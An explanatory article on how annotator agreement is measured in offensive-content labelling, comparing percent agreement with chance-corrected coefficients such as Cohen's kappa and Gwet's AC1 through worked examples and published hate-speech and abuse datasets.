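# Percent agreement and chance-corrected agreement in labelling offensive content, and why reliability falls as labels multiply

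## How annotator agreement is measured

Annotation means reading items one at a time and attaching labels to them. An item can be a comment, post, prompt or model response, and the annotator can be a crowd worker, a trained moderator or another model. Annotators often disagree about what is offensive or harmful, so researchers usually have several of them label the same items and publish how often their labels matched.

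The agreement figure matters because developers train content filters and safety classifiers on such labels. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, trained a hate-speech classifier on crowd workers' judgements. Researchers also treat labels as the correct answers when testing these systems. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, scored a commercial filter (Perspective API) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against human labels on tweets.

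### One comment, three questions

In an invented example, three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, read this comment under a cooking video: "Ketchup on pasta? You absolute walnut, someone should lock you out of your own kitchen."

Suppose the only question is whether the comment is offensive. Ana and Ben answer yes. Cleo takes it for friendly teasing and answers no.

With a three-way label, the annotators choose one of three exclusive categories. In the scheme of Tonneau and colleagues, "hate" attacks or incites violence against a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. "Offensive" covers abusive, profane or insulting language without such a target, and everything else is "neutral". People who put ketchup on pasta are not a protected group, so Ana and Ben choose "offensive" rather than "hate", and Cleo chooses "neutral".

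Finally, the annotators get a list of harm types (insult, profanity, threat, misogyny) and tick all that apply. Ana and Ben both tick "insult", Ben also ticks "threat" because of the locked kitchen, and Cleo ticks nothing. Real datasets work this way too. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of labelled song segments, has one main toxicity label and separate fields for profanity, drug references, misogyny, violence, gang references and "other".

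Ana and Ben match fully on the first two questions but only partly on the third, even though neither changed their mind between questions. The questions differ in their label set, meaning all the labels an annotator may choose from.

The prevalence of a label is the share of labelling decisions that use it, and it depends heavily on where the items come from. Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples from a full day of Twitter and found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. Davidson's team sampled tweets that contained terms from a lexicon of hate speech. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, reused their data and reports that 5.8% of the tweets were labelled hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. The choice of tweets probably explains much of this twentyfold gap in hateful tweets, although the two projects also defined hate speech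 differently.

### Counting matches

Percent agreement between two annotators is the percentage of items to which they gave the same label. In their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators label each of 100 utterances as a statement or a request for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so percent agreement is 70%.

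Agreement is meaningful only if the annotators work independently. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators settled their differences by discussion to produce a reference set for testing models. The agreement figures come from their labels before the discussion, since afterwards the labels would have matched completely.

With three or more annotators an item can be partly agreed on, and there are two ways to handle it. The strict way counts only the items on which everyone agrees. The more usual way, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971, counts pairs of annotators. On the yes/no question about the ketchup comment, Ana and Ben match, but neither matches Cleo. One pair in three agrees, so the comment scores 1/3 by pairs and 0 by unanimity. In general, if c annotators label an item and n of them choose a particular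 label, then

agreement on the item = sum over labels of n(n − 1), divided by c(c − 1)

and percent agreement is the average of this over all items. As Artstein and Poesio point out, the result is the same as working out the two-annotator figure for every pair of annotators and taking the mean.

Adding annotators widens the gap between pairwise agreement and unanimous agreement. If every item has an obvious yes/no answer and each annotator mislabels a random 10% of items, any two annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, however many annotators there are. But three annotators are unanimous on only 73% of items, and nine on 39%, even though each annotator's error rate is unchanged.

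*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) compares the outputs of nine offensive-speech classifiers on comments tied to three American news networks. Nearly half of the comments received no flags, about 17.5% received exactly one, and only 0.03% received all nine. If agreement requires unanimity, a comment with one flag counts as disagreement, although 28 of its 36 pairs of classifiers agree. Unanimous agreement over the whole collection is therefore a little under 50%, while agreement averaged over pairs would be about 80%.

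The same calculation can be done for Davidson and colleagues' dataset, where most tweets had three human annotators. All the annotators chose "hate speech" for 1.3% of tweets, "offensive" for 53% and "neither" for 11.8%, so 66% of tweets had unanimous labels. Nearly all the rest split two to one, which means one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, and this brings average pairwise agreement to roughly 77%. The paper reports 92% agreement, which matches neither figure. That score came from the crowdsourcing platform, CrowdFlower, and the paper does not explain how the platform calculated it.

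A figure of "92% agreement" for three or more annotators can't be interpreted without knowing what was counted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, mixes two measures. It defines raw agreement as the fraction of items on which all annotators agree, but its formula for Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several annotators, uses observed agreement averaged over pairs of annotators. Putting the unanimity figure into that formula gives too low a result whenever only some of the annotators agree on an item.

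### Agreement and correctness

These counts estimate reliability, the extent to which independent annotators would reproduce the same labels. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. For example, annotators could easily apply the rule "flag every comment that contains a slur" consistently, but they would mislabel every comment that quotes a slur to object to it.

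Davidson and colleagues found a tweet in their data that asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name Redskins and had been labelled "hate speech". Labels required a majority, so most of the annotators who read the tweet must have made the same mistake. Davidson and colleagues suggest that they skimmed it and picked out the offensive word. Percent agreement counts their matching answers as a success. Annotators also missed some hate speech, including a tweet about "subhuman trash" that the trained classifier labelled correctly.

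Disagreement is a little more informative about error. If a yes/no question has a right answer and two annotators differ, one of them is wrong, so a pair who differ on 6% of items must have an average error rate of at least 3%. There is no matching upper limit, because both could be wrong on any number of the remaining items. Some questions may have no single right answer. In that case, as James notes, low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material, and it is hard to say that either annotator is mistaken.

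Checking whether labels are correct requires a reference other than the annotators' agreement with each other. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known positive examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed any of them. This is a good way to catch inattention, but it would do much less to catch a misreading of borderline tweets that all the annotators shared.

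### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who never read the comments would still agree on some of them. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who introduced kappa in 1960, started from this problem. McHugh recounts in *Interrater Reliability* (2012) that Cohen reasoned that annotators who don't know the answer will guess, and some of their guesses will match. If both toss a coin on a yes/no question, they agree half the time.

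Annotators agree by chance far more often when one label dominates. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects by chance alone. Their ratings are statistically independent, so knowing one observer's rating doesn't help predict the other's.

The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale what is left:

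coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of a chance-corrected coefficient is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficient is 1 when annotators agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Measures of this form differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, uses each annotator's own label frequencies. For each label, kappa multiplies the share of items the first annotator gave that label by the share the second annotator gave it, then adds up the products.

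For example, Ana and Ben each read the same 1,000 comments and flag 50 as offensive. Their flags overlap on 20 comments.

| | Ben flags | Ben does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana flags** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Ana does not flag** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They match on the 20 comments that both flag and the 920 that neither flags, so observed agreement is 940/1,000 = 0.94. For chance agreement, each flags 5% of comments and passes 95%. The chance that both flag a given comment is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both pass it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which add up to 0.905. Then

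kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

Two people who each flagged 5% of the comments at random would agree on 90.5% of them on average. Ana and Ben agree on 35 more comments than that, out of a possible 95.

If two annotators each flagged 50 of 1,000 comments but never the same one, percent agreement would still be 90%, and kappa would be about −0.05. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) work through this pattern on 100 items in *The Kappa Statistic*. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and two annotators who each flagged tweets at random at that rate would agree on 99.4% of them.

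Percent agreement is also a poor way to compare studies. Ana and Ben agreed on 94% of items, and the two annotators in Artstein and Poesio's utterance example agreed on only 70%, yet the two pairs have almost the same kappa. The labels in the utterance example were more evenly spread, so chance agreement was only 0.54 and kappa was 0.35.

The 94% figure is still accurate. James considers percent agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability when labels are unbalanced. How much it misleads depends on what the labels are for. Of the 940 matches, 920 are comments that both annotators let through. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on measuring reliability when items can carry several labels, points out that confirming the absence of something rare is sometimes an important part of the task. Those 920 matches are useful for a filter that has to leave ordinary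 conversation alone. The labels are less useful to someone who wants examples of offensive comments to train on, because the annotators disagree about 60 of the 80 comments that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also needs careful interpretation, because the 0.905 assumes that the two annotators choose independently of each other. Artstein and Poesio acknowledge that this assumption has drawn much criticism. Real annotators agree that "Great recipe, thanks!" is harmless because it obviously is, not because they both guessed. A kappa of 0.37 means that Ana and Ben are a little over a third of the way from one particular baseline to perfect agreement. It doesn't mean that 37% of the labels are sound, or that 905 of the matches were accidents. Coefficients with a different baseline can give quite different values for the same 1,000 comments.

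## How chance-corrected coefficients treat rare labels

Ana and Ben agreed on 94% of their 1,000 comments, and their kappa is 0.37. Other published coefficients give 0.88 or 0.93 for the same table. All of them start from the same 940 matches and have the same form, so they differ only because each defines chance agreement differently.

Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see. Xie (2013), in *Agree or Disagree?*, a comparison of kappa with two of its rivals, writes it as

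coefficient = 1 − observed disagreement / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the number of disagreements expected if annotators chose labels without regard to the comments. Ana and Ben disagreed on 60 comments. Under kappa, the expected number is 95, so 60 looks poor. The expected number is 500 under the coefficient S and 905 under Gwet's AC1, so 60 looks very good under either one.

### What an uninformed annotator does

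The simplest model of chance agreement assumes that an uninformed annotator picks labels at random, each with equal probability. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein used it in 1954 for their coefficient S. On a yes/no question, two such annotators match half the time, so S for Ana and Ben is (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.88. Researchers have reinvented this coefficient several times. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, lists the G-index and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient among its other names. Xie adds PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which equals S when there are two labels. For a yes/no question, S is percent agreement on another scale, 2 × 0.94 − 1, so it doesn't depend on how often the annotators used each label.

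Scott's pi, from 1955, does take label frequencies into account. It models an uninformed annotator as drawing labels at random from the pooled frequencies of both annotators. Ana and Ben made 2,000 decisions between them, 100 of which were flags, so the pooled flag rate is 5%. Each of them also flagged 5%, so chance agreement is 0.905, the same as for kappa, and pi is also 0.37.

Cohen's kappa differs from pi only in keeping the two annotators' label frequencies separate. If Ana flags 8% of comments and Ben flags 2%, kappa's chance agreement is calculated as if each flagged comments at random at those rates.

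Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, covers any number of annotators and pools their label frequencies. Despite its name, it therefore extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and it is the same as pi when there are two annotators. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much confusion in later papers.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it calculates chance disagreement as if two labels were drawn from the pool without putting the first one back. Of the 2,000 labels in the example, 100 are flags and 1,900 are not, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.09505, compared with 0.095 for pi. Alpha is then 0.3687 and pi 0.3684. The difference matters only in very small samples, and the handbook chapter questions whether anyone needs the correction. Alpha is closer to pi than to Cohen's kappa because it ignores which annotator chose each label, although James describes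 it as equivalent to kappa for two annotators with no missing labels.

Researchers choose alpha mainly for two other reasons. It works when annotators skip some items, as long as each item used has at least two labels. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others. On the three-way question, a researcher could set the distance between "hate" and "offensive" at 0.5 and the distance from either of them to "neutral" at 1. Observed and expected disagreement then become average distances. Artstein and Poesio warn that the natural distances are often unclear, and that different choices give different alphas for the same labels.

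AC1 defines chance agreement differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that annotators know the answer for most items and toss a coin for the rest. Two annotators agree by chance when at least one of them guesses and their labels match. With a fair coin, their labels match half the time when either of them guesses.

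Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the annotators used the two labels. If p is the pooled flag rate, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half the labels are flags and 0 when all the labels are the same. Chance agreement is half of this, or 2p(1 − p). For Ana and Ben, an estimated 19% of the comments (4 × 0.05 × 0.95) involved a guess, and half of those, 9.5%, matched by chance. AC1 is therefore (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

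The table below gives the general formulas, with sums running over the q labels. For a given label, p is its share of both annotators' decisions combined, pA and pB are its shares of each annotator's decisions, and n is the number of times it occurs among all M decisions.

| Coefficient | An uninformed annotator | Chance agreement | Ana and Ben: chance | Ana and Ben: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
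| Bennett's S | picks every label equally often | 1/q | 0.500 | 0.88 |
| Scott's pi | draws from both annotators' pooled frequencies | Σ p² | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Cohen's kappa | draws from their own frequencies | Σ pA·pB | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Fleiss' kappa | draws from all annotators' pooled frequencies | Σ p² | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | draws from the pile of actual labels, without replacement | Σ n(n − 1) / M(M − 1) | 0.905 | 0.37 |
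| Gwet's AC1 | knows most answers and guesses evenly on the rest | Σ p(1 − p) / (q − 1) | 0.095 | 0.93 |

### Agreement on each label separately

A way around the choice of baseline is to report agreement for each label on its own. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, an article for medical readers, recommends this as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table. The two figures are

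positive agreement = 2 × (both flag) / (Ana's flags + Ben's flags) = 40/100 = 0.40

negative agreement = 2 × (neither flags) / (Ana's passes + Ben's passes) = 1,840/1,900 = 0.97

Positive agreement is the probability that, for a flag picked at random, the other annotator flagged the same comment. For these 100 flags, it is 40%.

Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and two annotators use it equally often, kappa is approximately equal to positive agreement, the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave. Pi is exactly equal to positive agreement plus negative agreement minus 1, which here is 0.40 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.37. When offensive comments are rare, negative agreement is almost always close to 1, so pi is only slightly below positive agreement.

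Neither figure is corrected for chance. If annotators flag comments at random, their positive agreement will on average equal the share they flag, so it will be 0.05 if they flag 5% of comments and 0.5 if they flag half. A positive agreement of 0.40 is therefore much better than guessing at the 5% rate but worse than guessing at the 50% rate.

### How prevalence changes kappa

Suppose every comment is either offensive or harmless, and each annotator independently mislabels a random 10% of comments. Any two annotators then agree on 82% of comments, regardless of what share is offensive.

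Kappa does depend on the mix. If a share t of the comments is truly offensive, each annotator flags 90% of these and 10% of the rest, so the flag rate is f = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t. Two people flagging at random at this rate disagree on a share 2f(1 − f) of comments. Therefore

kappa = 1 − 0.18 / 2f(1 − f)

When half the comments are offensive, f is 0.5, the denominator is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. When 5% are offensive, f is 0.14, the denominator is 0.24 and kappa is 0.25. The same calculation gives the other rows.

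| Truly offensive | Percent agreement | Flag rate | Kappa | Positive agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 82% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 82% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 82% | 10.8% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The annotators are equally careful in every row, yet kappa falls by almost 90%. Gwet derives the general form of this effect and treats it as a defect of the coefficient.

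Flags do become less accurate down the table, though, as offensive comments get rarer. With a 50:50 mix, nine flags in ten are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 comments are truly offensive, an annotator on average catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 9 of 108 flags are correct. The two annotators both flag about 18 of the same comments, roughly 10 of which are harmless. An annotator who passed everything without reading would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for these two.

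According to Xie, Werner Vach defended kappa in 2005 by distinguishing the effect of the observed label frequencies, which kappa is designed to correct for, from the effect of the true share of positive items. Vach considered the second effect negligible. It is not negligible in the 10% model, where changing the true share moves kappa from 0.64 to 0.07.

The size of the drop depends heavily on how often annotators flag harmless comments. In the model, they do so at the same rate as they miss offensive ones, which seems too pessimistic when most comments are plainly harmless. If annotators still miss 10% of offensive comments but wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones, kappa is 0.80 when half the comments are offensive, 0.73 at 5% and 0.42 at 1%. As offensive comments become rarer, even a small rate of false alarms eventually produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

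In the model, the annotators' errors are also independent. In real data, both annotators may mislabel the same sarcastic comment in the same way, which counts as agreement.

### The "kappa paradox"

In 1990 the medical researchers Feinstein and Cicchetti drew wide attention to cases in which agreement is high but kappa is low, which are still called a "paradox". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a more recent review, calls a low kappa with high percent agreement for a rare disease "a highly contradictory result".

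Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, illustrates this complaint with two invented tables. In each, two raters agree on 85 of 100 subjects. In the balanced table, they both choose category 1 for 40 subjects and category 2 for 45, and kappa is 0.70. In the skewed table, the counts are 80 and 5, and kappa is 0.32. AC1 is 0.70 for the balanced table and 0.81 for the skewed one. Gwet finds a reliability of 0.32 difficult to justify because the raters agree equally often in both tables.

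Agreement on each label, measured separately, justifies the skewed table's lower coefficient fairly well. In the balanced table, agreement is 0.84 for category 1 and 0.86 for category 2. In the skewed table, it is 0.91 for the common category and 0.40 for the rare one. The two raters in the skewed table chose the rare category 25 times in total, and in 15 of those cases the other rater chose the common category.

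Gwet's 2008 paper gives a starker example, in which two raters classified 125 participants and agreed on 94.4% of them, yet pi was −0.03. Gwet expects high reliability from raters who agree this often. But these two never agreed on who belonged in the rare category, since one put two participants there and the other put in five different ones.

Gwet's theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. Ana and Ben didn't label every comment at random, so it seems wrong to subtract 0.905. The handbook chapter goes further and argues that when the annotators' labels depend on what is in the comments, multiplying their label frequencies no longer measures any agreement that took place. Only guesses can match by luck, and under Gwet's model a guess matches half the time, so chance agreement can't exceed 0.5.

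This model gives a target for checking the coefficients. Gwet removes the items on which the annotators matched by luck, then takes the share of the remaining items on which both knew the answer. The 10% error model fits this description because getting 10% of comments wrong is the same as tossing a coin on 20% of them. Both annotators know the answer for 0.8² = 64% of comments. At least one guesses on the other 36%, and half of those match by luck. The target is therefore 0.64/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78 at every prevalence. As offensive comments become rare, AC1 in the table above rises towards this value, while kappa moves away from it.

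Gwet's simulations show the same pattern. With 95% of participants in one category and each rater guessing 5% of the time, kappa fell short of the target by 32% to 39% on average, depending on the sample size. AC1 was within 1% of the target.

The weak point is the "true" value against which the coefficients are compared. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that Gwet built it from the same assumptions as AC1, so AC1 unsurprisingly comes closest. The value is also an average over all items. In the row with 1% offensive comments, the annotators know the answer for 80% of comments, but 11 of their 12 flags are wrong. The AC1 of 0.78 reflects their knowledge, nearly all of which concerns harmless comments, while the kappa of 0.07 reflects how poorly the labels separate offensive comments from harmless ones.

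Poor separation can obscure real differences. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an epidemiological article, links kappa to how much labelling errors weaken an association researchers are trying to measure. Suppose 2% of comments on one forum are offensive and 1% on another. Annotators with a 10% error rate would flag 11.6% of comments on the first and 10.8% on the second, so a twofold difference would look like a difference of 7%. If the true shares were 40% and 20%, they would flag 42% and 26%, and the difference would still be obvious.

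### How much evidence a skewed sample contains

Artstein and Poesio accept that annotators can agree on most items, label most of them correctly and still get a low coefficient. They consider this justified because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, annotators who make no distinctions at all can also reach high agreement and accuracy, so the test is whether annotators agree on the rare label.

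If Cleo had passed all 1,000 comments and Ana had flagged 50, they would agree on 95%, and kappa would be exactly 0. If neither had flagged anything, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, since the formula becomes 0/0. Xie finds a value of 0 hard to accept when qualified raters agree so often, but also reports a 2004 answer from Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda. They said that a kappa of 0 means either that the raters can't detect differences between the subjects or that there are hardly any differences to detect. Their answer is convincing for offensive content, because we couldn't tell from 1,000 identical labels whether Cleo had good judgement.

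Kappa is also unstable when a sample contains only a few offensive comments. Tonneau and colleagues found about three hateful tweets per thousand in ordinary Twitter traffic. If two annotators each flag three tweets in a thousand and have two of them in common, kappa is 0.67. With only one in common, kappa falls to 0.33, while percent agreement falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff advises using a sample in which each category is frequent enough to produce at least five chance agreements. Ana and Ben would need 2,000 comments, because two people who each flag 5% of comments at random will both flag one in 400 on average. At the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found, they would need nearly 600,000 tweets. Nobody will label that many twice, so researchers have to enrich the sample with likely offensive items. This gives the annotators a fairer test,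 but it also changes the prevalence, so the kappa from the enriched sample won't apply to ordinary traffic.

### AC1 for annotators who guess

Two annotators who each flag a random 5% of comments agree on 90.5% of them and have a kappa of 0. Their AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.90, which is close to the 0.93 for Ana and Ben, who read the comments.

Even if each annotator flagged 50 of 1,000 comments and never the same one, AC1 would fall only a little further, to 0.89. For any two annotators who each flag 5% of comments, AC1 therefore lies between 0.89, when they flag none of the same comments, and 1, when they flag exactly the same ones. This narrow range is probably part of the reason AC1 varied much less from sample to sample than kappa did in Gwet's simulations.

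Vach and Gerke trace the behaviour to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two people flagging at random at the same rate p disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As offensive comments become rarer, the expected disagreement shrinks and AC1 rises for a given percent agreement, while kappa falls.

The random flaggers break Gwet's assumption that someone who guesses on every comment flags half of them. Under that assumption, two people who always guess get an AC1 of 0, and a flag rate of 5% is a sign that the annotators rarely guessed. Gwet concedes that a guess may not always be 50:50, and in content labelling it often won't be. A bored crowd worker who has noticed that most comments are harmless can click "not offensive" nearly every time, and AC1 gives no protection against this.

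Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, but they reject it as a replacement for kappa and warn against applying kappa's verbal scales ("moderate", "substantial") to it. Their position is stronger for offensive content, where the difficulty is usually recognising the rare label, and a high AC1 on its own is weak evidence that annotators can recognise that label. *Multi-Label Agreement* recommends choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with percent agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. This makes it harder to choose a coefficient of 0.93 over one of 0.37 just because it is higher.

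### Annotators who flag at different rates

Feinstein and Cicchetti described another paradox, in which kappa rises when two annotators differ in how often they use a label. Suppose Ana flags 600 of 1,000 comments and Ben flags 200, all of them among Ana's 600. They match on 600 comments, and kappa is 0.29. If each instead flags 400 and they share 200, they still match on 600 comments, but kappa is 0.17, while pi is 0.17 in both cases.

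Xie gives a formula, due to Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, that combines this effect with the effect of prevalence. For a yes/no question,

kappa = (S − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

PI, the prevalence index, is the share of items that both annotators flag minus the share that neither flags. BI, the bias index, is the difference between their flag rates. In the original table, S is 0.88, PI is 0.02 − 0.92 = −0.90 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.37. Unless the annotators agree on everything, kappa falls as PI moves further from zero with S and BI fixed, and rises as the gap between their flag rates widens with S and PI fixed.

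Artstein and Poesio think this is less odd than it sounds. Kappa's chance term accounts for Ana being strict and Ben being lenient, so the baseline already includes part of their disagreement. They compare this to consulting an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst. The two will often disagree, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Similarly, a comment that even lenient Ben flags is probably offensive.

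However, they recommend coefficients with pooled frequencies, such as pi, Fleiss' kappa or alpha, for judging a whole dataset. Researchers often have two or more people label a small sample to measure agreement, and then give each remaining comment to a single annotator. Whether a comment is flagged then depends partly on whether Ana or Ben labels it, so the difference in their strictness should count as unreliability. The choice of coefficient matters less as the number of annotators grows. In a study by the same two researchers with 18 annotators, pooled and individual frequencies gave almost identical values.

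Different flag rates also put a ceiling on kappa. If Ana flags 80 of 1,000 comments and Ben flags 20, all of them among Ana's 80, they match on 940 comments and kappa is 0.38. No higher value is possible with those flag rates, because Ben has no more flags to match. Percent agreement, positive agreement, pi, S and AC1 are all the same as when each flagged 50 comments and 20 of them overlapped. But in that case Ana and Ben often picked different comments as offensive, whereas here they disagree only about how offensive a comment must be to get flagged. Clearer guidelines might be enough to fix that.

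## Studies that report percent agreement and kappa for the same labels

*Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016) reports both percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa for four sets of labels. Trained annotators and crowd workers both answered a yes/no question and a more detailed one about reader comments from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News.

### Trained annotators and crowd workers at Yahoo

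Nobata and colleagues had three trained annotators label each of several thousand comments as clean or abusive. For abusive comments, the annotators also marked subtypes: hate speech (an attack on a group defined by race, religion, gender or a similar characteristic), derogatory language (any other attack on a person or group) and profanity. A comment could have several subtypes. Nobata and colleagues then gave a shortened version of the guidelines to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, who earned two cents per comment and could each label at most 50.

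| Annotators | Question | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Clean or abusive | 92.2% | 0.843 | 0.50 |
| Crowd | Clean or abusive | 86.7% | 0.401 | 0.78 |
| Trained | Subtypes of abuse | 60.3% | 0.456 | 0.27 |
| Crowd | Subtypes of abuse | 40.5% | 0.213 | 0.24 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from the formula for kappa: chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

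On the yes/no question, the crowd workers agreed only 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained annotators, yet their kappa was less than half as high. Nobata and colleagues concluded that the crowd's agreement was much worse, and that crowdsourcing might need more training or more workers per comment. But the two kappas correct for very different levels of chance agreement, 0.50 for the trained annotators and 0.78 for the crowd. If chance agreement were 0.50 for both groups, the crowd's 86.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.73, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.44 to 0.11. If it were 0.78 for both, the trained annotators' 92.2% would give a kappa of 0.65, and the gap would be 0.25. Much of the gap may therefore come from how evenly each group's labels were spread.

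The trained annotators' labels were probably split evenly between clean and abusive because of how the researchers selected the comments. To test their classifier, they picked 1,000 comments that the majority had marked clean and 1,000 that the majority had marked abusive. All three annotators agreed on 1,766 of these and two out of three agreed on the other 234, so average pairwise agreement was (1,766 + 234/3)/2,000 = 0.922. This matches the published figure, which suggests that the kappa of 0.843 was also calculated on the balanced set, although the paper doesn't fully explain the calculation.

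Ordinary Yahoo comments were much less evenly split between abusive and non-abusive. In an earlier collection from Yahoo Finance, which Nobata and colleagues also used, about 5.9% were abusive. If two annotators each mislabelled a random 4% of the comments in that collection, they would agree on about 92% of them, but their kappa would be around 0.55.

The paper doesn't describe the mix of comments that the crowd workers saw. A chance agreement of 0.78 means that one of the two labels, presumably "abusive", made up about 13% of their choices. If they labelled a sample of mostly clean comments, 13% could be close to the true share, and the rarity of abuse would explain much of the low kappa. If they labelled the balanced set, they caught at most about a quarter of the abusive comments, and the low kappa reflects poor labelling. Either way, when one crowd worker chose the rarer label, another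 worker chose it for the same comment just under half the time.

Percent agreement and kappa both fell sharply for the subtypes. The trained annotators' kappa fell because their disagreement rose about fivefold, from 7.8% to 39.7%, while the disagreement expected by chance rose only from 50% to 73%. The crowd workers' percent agreement fell by more than half, and their kappa by almost half.

Nobata and colleagues don't explain how they scored comments with several subtypes, but they probably counted each combination, such as "derogatory and profane", as a separate label. The three subtypes plus "clean" make only four labels. Chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is lowest when all labels are equally common, and with four labels it can't go below 0.25, yet the crowd's chance agreement was 0.24. If each combination was a separate label, two annotators who both marked profanity counted as disagreeing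 completely when only one of them also marked derogatory language.

The classifier did worse on the comments that the trained annotators disagreed about. Its F-score, which combines missed abuse and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.84 on the unanimous comments and 0.43 on the 234 disputed ones. Nobata and colleagues give "or you could...you know...shoot them" as an example of a comment that is hard to judge without the rest of the thread.

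### A platform score of 92%

Davidson and colleagues reported 92% agreement for their three-way labels, which is higher than both the share of tweets with unanimous labels (66%) and average pairwise agreement (about 77%). The figure was probably an average of confidence scores from CrowdFlower, the crowdsourcing platform. According to *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021), a confidence score measures agreement on an item, weighted by each worker's trust score, which is their accuracy on test questions with known answers. *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, from Appen, which took over the platform, describes adding up the trust scores of the workers who gave each answer and choosing the answer with the greatest confidence. In effect, the confidence score is the winning answer's share of the total trust.

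If three workers have equal trust, a two-to-one split has a confidence score of 0.67 but a pairwise agreement of 0.33. The average confidence for these tweets would then be about 89%. It would be higher if workers in the minority tended to have lower trust, so 92% is plausible, although Davidson and colleagues don't confirm that the platform calculated it this way.

This kind of score is high even when workers label at random. Three workers who tossed coins on a yes/no question would average 75%. Three who chose labels at random in the proportions of Davidson and colleagues' final dataset, where 77% of tweets are "offensive", would average about 81%. If the workers used the labels in those proportions, chance agreement between two workers would be about 0.63, and the pairwise agreement of 77% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.4.

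This is only an estimate, but anyone can do the exact calculation from the public file. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive* shows that the file lists how many votes each label received on every tweet. Some tweets have votes from more than three people, because their first labels seemed unreliable.

Agreement was much lower on the rare label than on the common ones. Annotators were unanimous on only about a quarter of the 5% of tweets that a majority called "hate speech", compared with 70% of those that a majority called offensive and 71% of those that a majority called "neither". The classifier trained on these labels was also weaker on hate speech. Its precision, the share of its labels that matched the human ones, was 0.91 overall but 0.44 for hate speech.

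### When the rare label appears only a few times

Studies from 2026 more often report several measures together, so readers can see how many items each figure depends on. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave as mental-health counsellors, using GPT-4o mini to judge how harmful each conversation was. To check this judge, two experts independently marked 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The study left out neutral verdicts.

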